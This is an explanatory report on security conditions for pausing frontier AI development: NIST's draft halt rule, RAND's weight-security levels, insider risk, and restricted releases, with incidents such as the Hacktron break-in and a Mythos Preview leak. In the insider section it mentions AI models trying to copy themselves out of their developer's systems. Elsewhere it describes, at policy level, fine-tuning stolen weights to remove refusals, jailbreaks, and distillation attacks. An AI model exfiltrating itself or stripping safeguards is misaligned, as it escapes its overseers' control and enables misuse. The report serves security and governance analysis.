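# Security conditions for pausing or changing frontier AI development

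## What does it mean to manage misuse risk by keeping a model confidential?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its time. Training one takes an enormous amount of computing, but the result is a set of files containing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. There are typically tens of billions of them or more. Anyone who copies those files and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own systems and sell access over the internet, so customers send questions and receive only the answers.

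Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from people who deliberately use a model to do damage. The standard worries are that a model could help with chemical or biological weapons or with attacks on computer networks. One way to limit this risk is to keep the model away from people who would misuse it. This requires confidentiality, which means preventing anyone unauthorized from getting the weights or the information needed to recreate the model. It usually also requires restricted access, which means the developer keeps the model on its own systems and limits who can use it or which functions they can use.

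If confidentiality fails, a developer who relied on it to prevent misuse will have a model in circulation that it would never knowingly have released. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, therefore advises in draft guidance written by its AI Safety Institute that a developer should build such a model only once the risk of outsiders gaining access to it is low enough, and should change course or stop if that risk rises. NIST published this rule in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and reworded it six months later in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Both versions of the guidance are voluntary.

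### What a thief gets

Many of the safeguards around a commercial model are separate from its weights. Classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for signs of misuse, run on the developer's servers, and a thief can run the model without them. The developer can also ban accounts, log usage and withdraw the model from service, but these measures work only on people who use the model through the developer.

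Other safeguards are built into the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some leave dangerous material, such as data on viruses and toxins, out of the training data. But someone who steals the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and teach it to stop refusing. The thief can also train it on the material the developer left out, a limit of data filtering that NIST acknowledges in its appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The same draft lists training methods that make it "more difficult", though not impossible, to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The safeguards that still work after a theft are mostly outside the AI company. For example, firms that make DNA to order can still screen their customers' orders.

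Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, commented on the 2024 draft in a paper with the same title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The paper gives three reasons why open models, whose weights the developer publishes on purpose, might increase misuse risk: users can remove the safety measures, release is irreversible, and the developer cannot shut out particular people such as terrorists. These reasons also apply to a stolen model, except that the thief decides who else gets a copy.

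### Access and use

In a footnote to the 2025 draft, NIST distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use, a distinction that the word "misuse" tends to blur. Unauthorized access means reaching a model, its weights or the means to recreate it without being granted any access, as when a hacker breaks into the developer's network. Unauthorized use means using legitimately granted access for a forbidden purpose. A typical example is a customer with a valid account who jailbreaks the model by wording a request so that it answers despite its training to refuse.

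A developer needs network security, limits on which employees can access the weights, and controls that require two people to act together to guard against intruders. It needs refusal training, classifiers and monitoring to guard against misuse by its own customers. NIST treats the two problems under separate objectives, and only the objective on unauthorized access includes an instruction to halt development. If testers find that they can jailbreak a model, NIST advises strengthening the safeguards or modifying or delaying the deployment, presumably because the developer still holds the model and can take it offline.

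Some cases fit this division badly. An employee who is allowed to work with the model but steals its weights already had access, so the footnote's definition does not cover him, yet NIST places insiders under the objective on unauthorized access. A customer might also ask a very large number of questions to rebuild the model from the answers, either through an extraction attack, which recovers parts of the model itself, or through distillation, which trains another model on the outputs to copy its abilities. The footnote would classify this as unauthorized use because the customer had an account. The draft's glossary would classify it as unauthorized access, which it defines to include obtaining without permission any information that substantially helps someone recreate the model or its dangerous capabilities. NIST also lists extraction attacks among the things that security should stop,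 so the glossary is probably the better guide to what the institute meant. The classification matters because a successful campaign of this kind gives the developer a reason to adjust or halt development if it counts as unauthorized access, but is a breach of the terms of service if it counts as unauthorized use.

### Which models the rule concerns

The halt rule applies only to a model that "relies on confidentiality" to manage misuse risk. A developer can check this by asking what would happen if the weights became public. If little would change, perhaps because equally capable models are already public, theft would be mainly a commercial loss. If many more people could then carry out a mass-casualty attack, the model is tolerable only while it stays confidential.

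NIST wants developers to judge a model's misuse risk by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Marginal risk can change without any change to the model. Once a competitor publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, keeping one's own weights secret does little to protect the public.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not NIST's, shows what the condition amounts to. Let *H* be the expected harm from misuse while the developer holds the model, *S* the expected harm once the weights are out, *T* the most harm that the developer is prepared to accept, and *p* the probability that the weights get out. The expected harm overall is

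(1 − *p*)*H* + *pS*.

If both *H* and *S* are below *T*, the value of *p* makes no difference and the developer could publish. If *H* is below *T* but *S* is above it, the model is acceptable only as long as

*p* ≤ (*T* − *H*) / (*S* − *H*).

Take invented figures of *T* = 1, *H* = 0.2 and *S* = 20. The probability of theft must then stay at or below about 4 percent. If a more capable successor doubles *S* to 40, the limit drops to about 2 percent. A developer whose security stands still can therefore end up on the wrong side of the line just by making better models. (The formula treats a stolen model as one that everybody has. A state that steals weights and keeps them to itself might do less damage than that, or more, but the developer has no say in it.)

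*p* depends on who is trying to gain access. In its chemical and biological appendix, NIST suggests that many risks come from unsophisticated actors, whom identity checks and basic limits on the online service will keep out. On this view, developers may not need the highest level of security for their weights unless they have identified a threat from sophisticated, well-funded attackers. This is plausible, since a lone amateur is unlikely to break into a well-run data centre. But the argument holds only if a sophisticated thief does not pass the weights on to amateurs.

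### The 2024 draft: an assessment before training

In July 2024 the institute stated under Objective 3 ("Manage the risks of model theft") that a developer should not build a model that relies on confidentiality unless the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated". The accompanying practices describe a procedure that begins before training.

The developer first forecasts what the planned model will be able to do, based on the measured abilities of existing models. It then writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, for what task and using which of its abilities, and sets an unacceptable level of risk for each profile. To assess the chance of theft, the developer considers the resources, motives, tactics and skill of each likely attacker. It also examines how well it complies with cybersecurity standards, what an insider could do, and perhaps how far a hired team of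 attackers gets when trying to break in.

Under NIST's Practice 3.2, the developer combines its forecast of dangerous capabilities with the estimated probability of theft and compares the result with its risk tolerance. It should then "adjust or halt further development" until the risk of theft is adequately managed and within the developer's own thresholds. It repeats the estimate periodically and before decisions that may significantly increase the dangerous capabilities. If an earlier assessment found the risk unacceptable, the developer reassesses it with the new security in place before going ahead.

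Under this procedure, the developer has to satisfy itself before going ahead, so development can stop without any sign of a break-in. NIST also suggested keeping the assessments as documentation to share with the public or with selected parties, so an outsider could at least ask whether the developer had made them. The procedure's weakness is that it depends on two forecasts, one about a model that does not exist yet and one about adversaries who hide what they are doing. The institute acknowledged elsewhere in the draft that predicting a model's abilities from its size and training is imprecise.

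### The 2025 draft: a warning along the way

The second draft, from January 2025, keeps the central sentence but moves it from the objective to the fifth recommendation under Practice 3.2, "Maintain security practices sufficient to prevent unauthorized access". It also makes three related changes.

The term changed from "theft" to "unauthorized access". The meaning changed less than the wording, because the 2024 glossary already defined model theft to include bypassing security measures to use a model without removing it. The new term fits that definition better, because an intruder who runs a model on the developer's own servers doesn't take any files, and under the old term a developer might have convinced itself that this wasn't theft.

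The second draft added the words "if necessary" to the objective's title. The 2024 objective already asked for protection "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk", but now the practices include that condition too. NIST has the developer first decide whether unauthorized access would pose or significantly increase misuse risk, and estimate that risk only if the answer is yes. This is common sense for a developer who intends to publish the weights anyway, and NIST's announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists a more proportional treatment of open models among the improvements. The drawback is that the developer judges its own model, and if it mistakenly answers "no", neither the halt rule nor the rest of the objective applies.

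The third change, to the trigger, matters most. In 2024, the instruction to adjust or halt followed from a scheduled comparison of predicted risk with the developer's tolerance. In 2025, it applies when the organization "is made aware of an increased risk of unauthorized access", and it lasts until that risk is "adequately managed". The 2025 version keeps the condition for starting development, in the sentence before that instruction, but drops the separate comparison, along with the periodic review and the advice to keep a record of it. The remaining documentation covers the evidence on the risk of unauthorized access and the security measures in place, but not the decision to go ahead.

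The new trigger helps in the middle of a training run because a developer that learns an employee has been copying passwords, or that its cloud provider runs software with a serious flaw, has a reason to act immediately instead of waiting for the next review. But the trigger only works if the developer learns of the problem. A company with poor intrusion detection learns of fewer problems than one with good detection, so under this wording it would halt less often.

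The trigger also barely addresses a model that turns out more capable than expected. As the arithmetic above shows, the danger can become unacceptable because a theft would do more harm, even if the chance of theft is unchanged. The 2024 procedure covered this case because the developer revisited its estimate before each step that might add dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether the 2025 wording covers it. NIST defines risk as a composite of probability and magnitude, so a more dangerous model arguably raises the "risk of unauthorized access" even if security is as good as before. But most readers would take the phrase to be about how good the security is.

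The drafts address stopping in one other place, the last row of an appendix table of possible safeguards. Under the 2024 draft, if no practically available safeguard is enough, taking theft and internal abuse into account, it may be appropriate to significantly change the development plan "or else not develop the model at all". The 2025 draft changed the ending to "including, if necessary, delaying the development of the model", though the row's label is still an instruction to stop.

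### What the drafts leave open

Neither draft defines "sufficiently mitigated" or "adequately managed". Under the 2024 draft, developers set their own risk thresholds in advance. This gave the phrases some meaning, since a company that went ahead after crossing its thresholds would at least have contradicted itself. In 2025 the institute dropped the step of identifying an unacceptable level of risk. It now suggests that developers consider risk in light of their "organizational risk tolerances", which they need not write down beforehand.

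Both drafts list evidence to examine but do not indicate what result would be good enough. If hired attackers spend two weeks trying to copy the weights and fail, that is reassuring evidence that the developer can keep out criminals with the same amount of time, but weaker evidence that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service with two years. A developer would need to know which attackers it must be able to keep out, and the drafts do not specify this, although RAND's security levels already provided a scale for it. It is also unclear what makes a developer "aware" of an increased risk. A confirmed intrusion surely does, but a rumour or a security bulletin about software widely used in the industry may or may not. "Adjust" could mean anything from moving the training run to a better-protected site to cutting the number of employees with access.

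Practice 3.2 of the 2025 draft also contains a tension. NIST opens it by advising security commensurate with the risk "to the extent possible", which seems to excuse a developer whose best efforts still fall short of the security its model needs. The fifth recommendation, however, would have that developer not build the model. This recommendation is more specific than the opening advice and should prevail, but NIST also says its recommendations may not be appropriate in all cases.

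### What the commenters said

According to NIST, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the 2024 draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, liked the part on theft best. But MIRI (2024) argued that developers should not be the only ones to set their risk thresholds, and that independent experts and the public should at a minimum be able to criticize them. It also wanted "red lines", firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model crosses certain capability thresholds in specific tests. Its example of a usable threshold was a promise not to deploy a model in a way that carries more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths, though it acknowledged that no good method exists for telling whether a developer has crossed such a line. For the most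 severe risks, it therefore asked for an independently assessed safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the activity is safe enough to go ahead.

Schuett and colleagues objected to the halt sentence itself. Practice 3.2 applied the term "risk threshold" to theft, which is a risk factor because it makes harm more likely but is not itself the harm. A developer that holds the chance of theft below 5 percent must still determine whether 5 percent is tolerable for that particular model, which depends on what a thief could do with it. The GovAI researchers also thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. They preferred capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must have matching safeguards in place. Tests can establish a model's abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.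 The researchers also advised developers to choose cloud providers carefully, because a provider's other customers might be able to spy on a model through shared hardware.

MIRI was less hopeful about tests. It considered measurements of AI capabilities so uncertain that they might not usefully guide action, for now and perhaps for a long time. Even if the GovAI researchers are right about tests, a capability test only helps estimate how bad a theft would be. The halt rule also depends on how likely a theft is, and neither submission gives a way to measure that.

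The 2025 draft drops the disputed use of "risk threshold", but NIST did not replace it with capability thresholds or red lines in the objective. The changes in favour of open models match what other commenters had requested. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), hosted on the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's website, the Center for Data Innovation asked for guidelines tailored to both closed and open-source models. The AI Alliance reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these comments led to the words "if necessary".

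The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, commented on the second draft but did not directly address the halt rule. It welcomed the fuller guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to deploy it or continue developing it. It also urged NIST to have developers consult independent experts with no strong interest in the outcome when drawing up threat profiles. That advice would help most in judging whether a model needs protecting at all, because this judgement draws on the threat profiles and is the one the 2025 draft leaves most to developers.

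### Where the guidance stands

NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The comment period on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025, and NIST has announced nothing further on the draft's page. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describing the draft as an active initiative as of August 2025, which is weak evidence that work continues.

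The AI Safety Institute wrote both drafts partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft came out. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a different brief but remains within NIST. The halt rule is still a recommendation in an unfinished document. Developers may meet the draft's objectives however they think appropriate, and the draft provides no penalty for ignoring them.

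## How secure must a developer be before it can rely on confidentiality?

NIST's draft rule does not specify which attackers a developer has to keep out before it builds a model that depends on confidentiality. RAND, an American research organization, provides a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report sorts attackers into five classes by their people, money, time and existing access, and defines a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at a given level should be able to hold off the matching class and every weaker one.

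| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, a log of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers and not on laptops, hardware keys for login, outside security reviews |
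| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with good access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even during use, vetting of investors |
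| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, equipment only from the developer itself or extremely reliable suppliers |

The labels in the second column are only examples. An attacker's class depends on its resources, so a gang with a hundred specialists and state-like infrastructure would be in the same class as the state agencies.

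### How RAND built the scale

Nevo and colleagues started from a list of 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are routine, such as tricking an employee out of a password or attacking software that nobody has updated. Others are exotic, such as reading the faint signals that computers give off, getting a spy hired, or staging an armed break-in. The list also includes extraction and distillation, which a thief can attempt as a paying customer. The team included an attack if they found evidence that it had been used, or if enough experts considered it likely or knew of secret cases.

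The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and scored how well each class of attacker could carry out each attack on an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. A defence against an attack is first included at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack.

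The security levels are less exact than they look. An attack that works for a crime syndicate one time in six still scores 1, so SL3 may include no specific defence against it. An attack also counts as a success even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights, so the scores are not probabilities of theft. The measures at each level are the minimum that experts thought necessary, and were not derived from building an SL3 system and attacking it. RAND (2024) describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also hedges its definitions, saying that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers and that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its own.

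### Which attackers SL3 leaves out

RAND designed SL3 to stop well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is therefore the lowest level worth considering for a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

SL3 is not designed to stop even routine operations by states. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, and it would be surprising if they did not target frontier AI developers. In the table of scores, nine of the 38 attacks (the accompanying text counts eight) are likely infeasible for crime syndicates and less capable attackers but feasible for at least some states. These include planting a job candidate, getting past physical access controls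 and breaking in with weapons.

A developer could therefore reasonably rely on SL3 if it could tolerate theft by a foreign state. It might be able to if the model's main danger is helping amateurs make poisons, provided the state kept the weights to itself. It is harder to argue that a developer could tolerate the theft of a model that is very good at hacking, because intelligence agencies are among those with the most use for it.

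The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3, but they disagreed more fundamentally about the levels above it. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

One of the disputed measures is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The weights of a frontier model are very large, so a limit can greatly slow their theft. A 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to transfer at a steady gigabit per second, but about 185 days at a megabit per second, which gives the developer far longer to notice. Some of the experts called such limits incredibly useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others considered them ineffective and severely disruptive. The effect of a limit presumably depends largely on what else has to use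 the connection, since a model that serves millions of customers must send out a lot of text.

Confidential computing, another SL4 measure, had much wider support. It uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model runs, so someone who takes over the surrounding computer still can't read them. In 2024, RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

### SL5 is still a plan

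In 2024 RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It estimated that developing and deploying the critical measures could take something like five years, and expected that developers would probably need help from the national security community. SL5 is hardest to achieve for a model that interacts with the internet, as every commercial chatbot must.

Since then, work on SL5 has moved from describing it to planning for it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it, partly because AI models increasingly empower attackers with few resources. A nonprofit SL5 Task Force was founded in March 2025. Its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, chip providers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In March 2026 the group produced a first draft standard,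 version 0.1. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 2028 or 2029 and calls for developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to.

The draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, mainly buildings, chips and staff. The developer would build, train and internally use its models on a network with no outside connection. Any system on that network that handles the weights directly would sit in a "weight enclave", a smaller zone that runs only approved code. Each enclave would occupy a single facility and have a deliberately narrow outbound connection, so anything too big for it would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

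An isolated network also cannot serve paying customers over the internet. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling public access to it. The design does little for a company that wants to sell its most dangerous model and also protect it from top state operations. RAND had already noted that supporting models in production at SL5 would need more research.

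Current hardware is also not secure enough. Thiergart and colleagues point out in their draft that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of their memory protection, and that makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement, and whether long-distance links between sites can be secure against states at all. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still ranks protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

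Therefore, if a developer concludes today that its next model needs SL5, it can't meet the condition for building that model, no matter how much it spends this year.

### Insiders and suppliers

Network and physical security do little to stop someone who already has access. Experts who disagreed about much else agreed with RAND's team that insiders are a significant source of risk. Nevo and colleagues estimate that bribery and extortion each have a 60 to 80 percent chance of working for the most capable attackers in the crime-syndicate class. For a top-priority state operation, they put the chance above 80 percent for bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. These are rough expert judgements about a company with basic security, but they show why an attacker might go through an employee instead of trying to breach the network.

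The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each authorized person has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of helping a thief, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63 percent with 1,000 such people and about 3 percent with 30. Real attackers look for vulnerable employees, such as those in debt, rather than choosing at random. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

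A developer can reduce the risk each person poses without removing them. Researchers can often do their jobs through software that runs experiments on the model but doesn't give them the model file. If two people must approve any unusual access, a thief has to corrupt both. The draft SL5 standard would require anyone entering the protected areas unescorted to hold the highest of five grades of internal clearance, and would require two people to be present. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that try to copy themselves out as insider threats, although this first version of the standard has no measures specific to them.

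Suppliers cause a similar problem. A developer relies on other companies' software, buildings and chips, and a flaw in any of these can let an attacker in. RAND scores attacks through purchased services, equipment and code as high as bribery, and higher for SL4-class attackers. RAND's SL3 therefore covers the whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

Spending more on one defence does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief needs only one route that works. If the main copy of the weights has excellent security but a forgotten second copy does not, the weights are only as secure as the second copy.

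### Where developers stand now

There is surprisingly little public evidence of how secure developers are. Several promise particular levels of security in their safety policies, but that doesn't show they have achieved them. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, for contributing to the draft SL5 standard. This is a sign of interest, but it isn't evidence about either company's own systems.

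The clearest outside view of frontier developers' security dates from 2024, when Nevo and colleagues listed urgent measures that these developers had "not yet comprehensively implemented", most of them achievable within about a year. They included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running insider threat programmes. These are SL2 and SL3 measures, so at least some frontier developers probably fell short of full SL3 at the time. They may have caught up in the more than two years since.

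In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expects this to become rarer. A developer that allowed it would fail one of the basic SL2 requirements. She also gives her own estimate of the current state of security, with the caveat that this is "not publicly stated anywhere".

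### The Hacktron break-in

In September 2026 Hacktron, a small security company, published an account of how it had broken into OpenAI two months earlier. It was working under OpenAI's programme that pays outsiders to find and report flaws. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers in India used Anthropic's Claude models to look for a way in through OpenAI's community forum, which runs on another company's software. One Claude model found flaws but could not exploit them. Anthropic released a stronger model that night, and the next day the researchers could get into the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees.

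The hack took less than three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three researchers, estimated that it would have taken him two to three months without Claude, and thought newer models might cut the time to less than a day. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* reports that the team could reach OpenAI's internal code through one employee's account. The wider project, which also found flaws affecting several other companies, cost less than $3,000 in AI usage. OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report. The researchers say they stopped as soon as they had proof and did not download any source code.

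Hacktron got into accounts, but in none of the reports of the break-in did it reach the systems that store OpenAI's models, and a sensible developer puts further barriers between an employee's chat account and those systems. Because the researchers stopped, we also can't know how far a real thief would have got. CBS News suggests that a hostile state could likely do what Hacktron did, perhaps faster. That is a fair conclusion about getting into accounts, but it doesn't follow that the attacker would then have reached the weights.

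The case is still a problem for anyone using RAND's scale. In time and money, the attack was closer to the SL2 class than to the SL3 class. The attackers had previously hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams, and they had a version of Claude for vetted security professionals with fewer restrictions than the public one, so an ordinary criminal could not simply have copied them. But when Nevo and colleagues marked the attacks whose nature they thought could change very rapidly, such as tricking employees and guessing passwords, they did not include finding new software flaws. If AI is making it cheap to find those flaws, attackers with small budgets can do things that RAND expected only of larger teams, and a developer's security level can fall even if its defenses stay the same.

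Confidentiality also covers the information needed to recreate a model, so access to staff accounts and code can matter even when the weights stay safe. RAND's follow-up on this problem, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), identifies 44 ways to obtain the techniques behind a model. Computer security alone can't contain these techniques, because one may be a few lines of code or something an engineer explains in conversation, whereas weights are a single large file that a developer can restrict access to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up each technique so that few people or systems hold all of it. A thief would still need computing power and data to train a model, so stealing techniques is a slower route to misuse than stealing weights.

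### From a chance of theft to a decision

A developer that knew its chance of theft could do the rest with a calculator. The following figures are all invented. Suppose the chance is 2 percent each month, and that it stays the same whatever happened before. The chance of getting through twelve months without a theft is 0.98 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 78.5 percent. The chance of a theft within the year is therefore

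1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5 percent.

Assume that a theft would cause $10 billion of harm on average, and that the developer has committed itself in advance to an expected harm of no more than $500 million a year. Multiplying 21.5 percent by $10 billion gives about $2.15 billion, more than four times the tolerance. (This leaves out misuse by the developer's own customers.) The developer can lower the result by improving its security, by building a weaker model, or by doing some of each:

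| Invented case | Monthly chance of theft | Chance over a year | Harm if stolen | Expected harm | Within $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 21.5% | $10 billion | $2.15 billion | No |
| Somewhat better security | 1% | 11.4% | $10 billion | $1.14 billion | No |
| Much better security | 0.4% | 4.7% | $10 billion | $0.47 billion | Yes |
| Weaker model | 2% | 21.5% | $2 billion | $0.43 billion | Yes |
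| Some of each | 1% | 11.4% | $4 billion | $0.45 billion | Yes |

If the developer insists on the stronger model, it needs to cut the monthly risk to about 0.43 percent, roughly a fifth of its starting level. Halving the risk is a substantial improvement, but it isn't enough in this case.

At the starting figures, expected harm reaches the developer's annual tolerance in about two and a half months. If better security is six months away, the expected harm from holding the model until then is about $1.14 billion.

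Real cases would need a separate estimate for each class of attacker, because both the probability of theft and the resulting harm differ. A crime syndicate might be less likely to succeed than a state but more likely to sell the weights to anyone who pays. Some people would also reject this method for catastrophes because they think a small chance of mass death is worse than its average suggests. They would want a lower limit on acceptable risk, but they would still need to know the chance of theft.

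### Why the probability is so poorly known

The answer depends on the invented monthly figure of 2 percent, and nobody has a good way to replace it with a real one. At 0.2 percent a month, the annual chance would be about 2.4 percent and the expected harm about $240 million, well within the tolerance. At 5 percent a month, they would be about 46 percent and $4.6 billion.

A developer can't learn much about its risk of theft from having had none so far. If the chance were 2 percent a month, it would get through three years without a theft about 48 percent of the time. It also can't estimate its risk from the rest of the industry, because so few cases are known. In 2024, RAND counted one known leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second.

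The known cases are also incomplete, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft can go unnoticed. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any estimate based on detected attacks will therefore be too low, especially for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 address.

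Companies may also keep quiet about the intrusions they do find. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology, but not into the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Hack Exposes Employee Forum, Raises Broader Security Concerns* (2024). *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) reports that the company did not inform outside authorities either. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024.

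Developers could use expert judgement instead, but it is weakest on attacks by states, where they need it most. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about amateurs and criminals than about states. Their scores also describe a single attempt, but a valuable model will attract many, and a state that has already built its tools and networks can try again at little extra cost. Even a good estimate would soon be out of date, as when Hacktron's prospects changed overnight because another company released a model.

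## How long, and against whom, does restricting access work?

A dangerous ability can spread even if no one steals the developer's weights, because people the developer would have turned away may have an equally capable model a few months later. A developer that relies on restricted access therefore also needs to know how long its lead will last and whom it is keeping out.

### Ways to restrict a finished model

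Restricting access is an option between publishing a model and not building it. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and found to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which would use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software got access, and Anthropic did not plan a general release. In June it added about 150 organizations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

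That same month, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 but gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted defenders. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that the underlying model is the same, but Mythos 5 lacks key safeguards. Anyone who gets around Fable 5's safeguards therefore has, in effect, the restricted model. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release.

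Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass, presumably of Fable 5's safeguards. Because Anthropic still held the weights, it could switch both models off for everyone, which nobody can do with an open-weight model.

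Anthropic later widened access to Mythos 5 again, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports. A successor, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to vetted organizations.

A developer can also release a model widely but withhold some of its functions. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026 after pausing parts of its work. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. This is close in practice to Anthropic's split release, except that OpenAI uses one product name instead of two.

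OpenAI also has a tiered programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security work that its standard safeguards would obstruct. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that users should be vetted and monitored more strictly as the model becomes more powerful or more permissive. If the risk rises, OpenAI can cut a user's quota, move the user to a lower tier or end access. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it could not rely on any single kind of safeguard, such as vetted access.

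These programmes also give AI companies a new kind of power, because the companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

### The Mythos Preview leak

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Bloomberg, as relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member's job at an Anthropic contractor gave the group some access. The group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks.

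Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Most other outlets repeated Bloomberg's report. CBS News obtained its own statement from Anthropic, which confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Anthropic had detected no breach beyond that environment.

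A week later Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reported that Anthropic said it had revoked the access and had no other concerns of this kind. Revoking access implies that someone had it, so this comes close to confirming the leak. The account of what the group did with the model still depends on Bloomberg's source.

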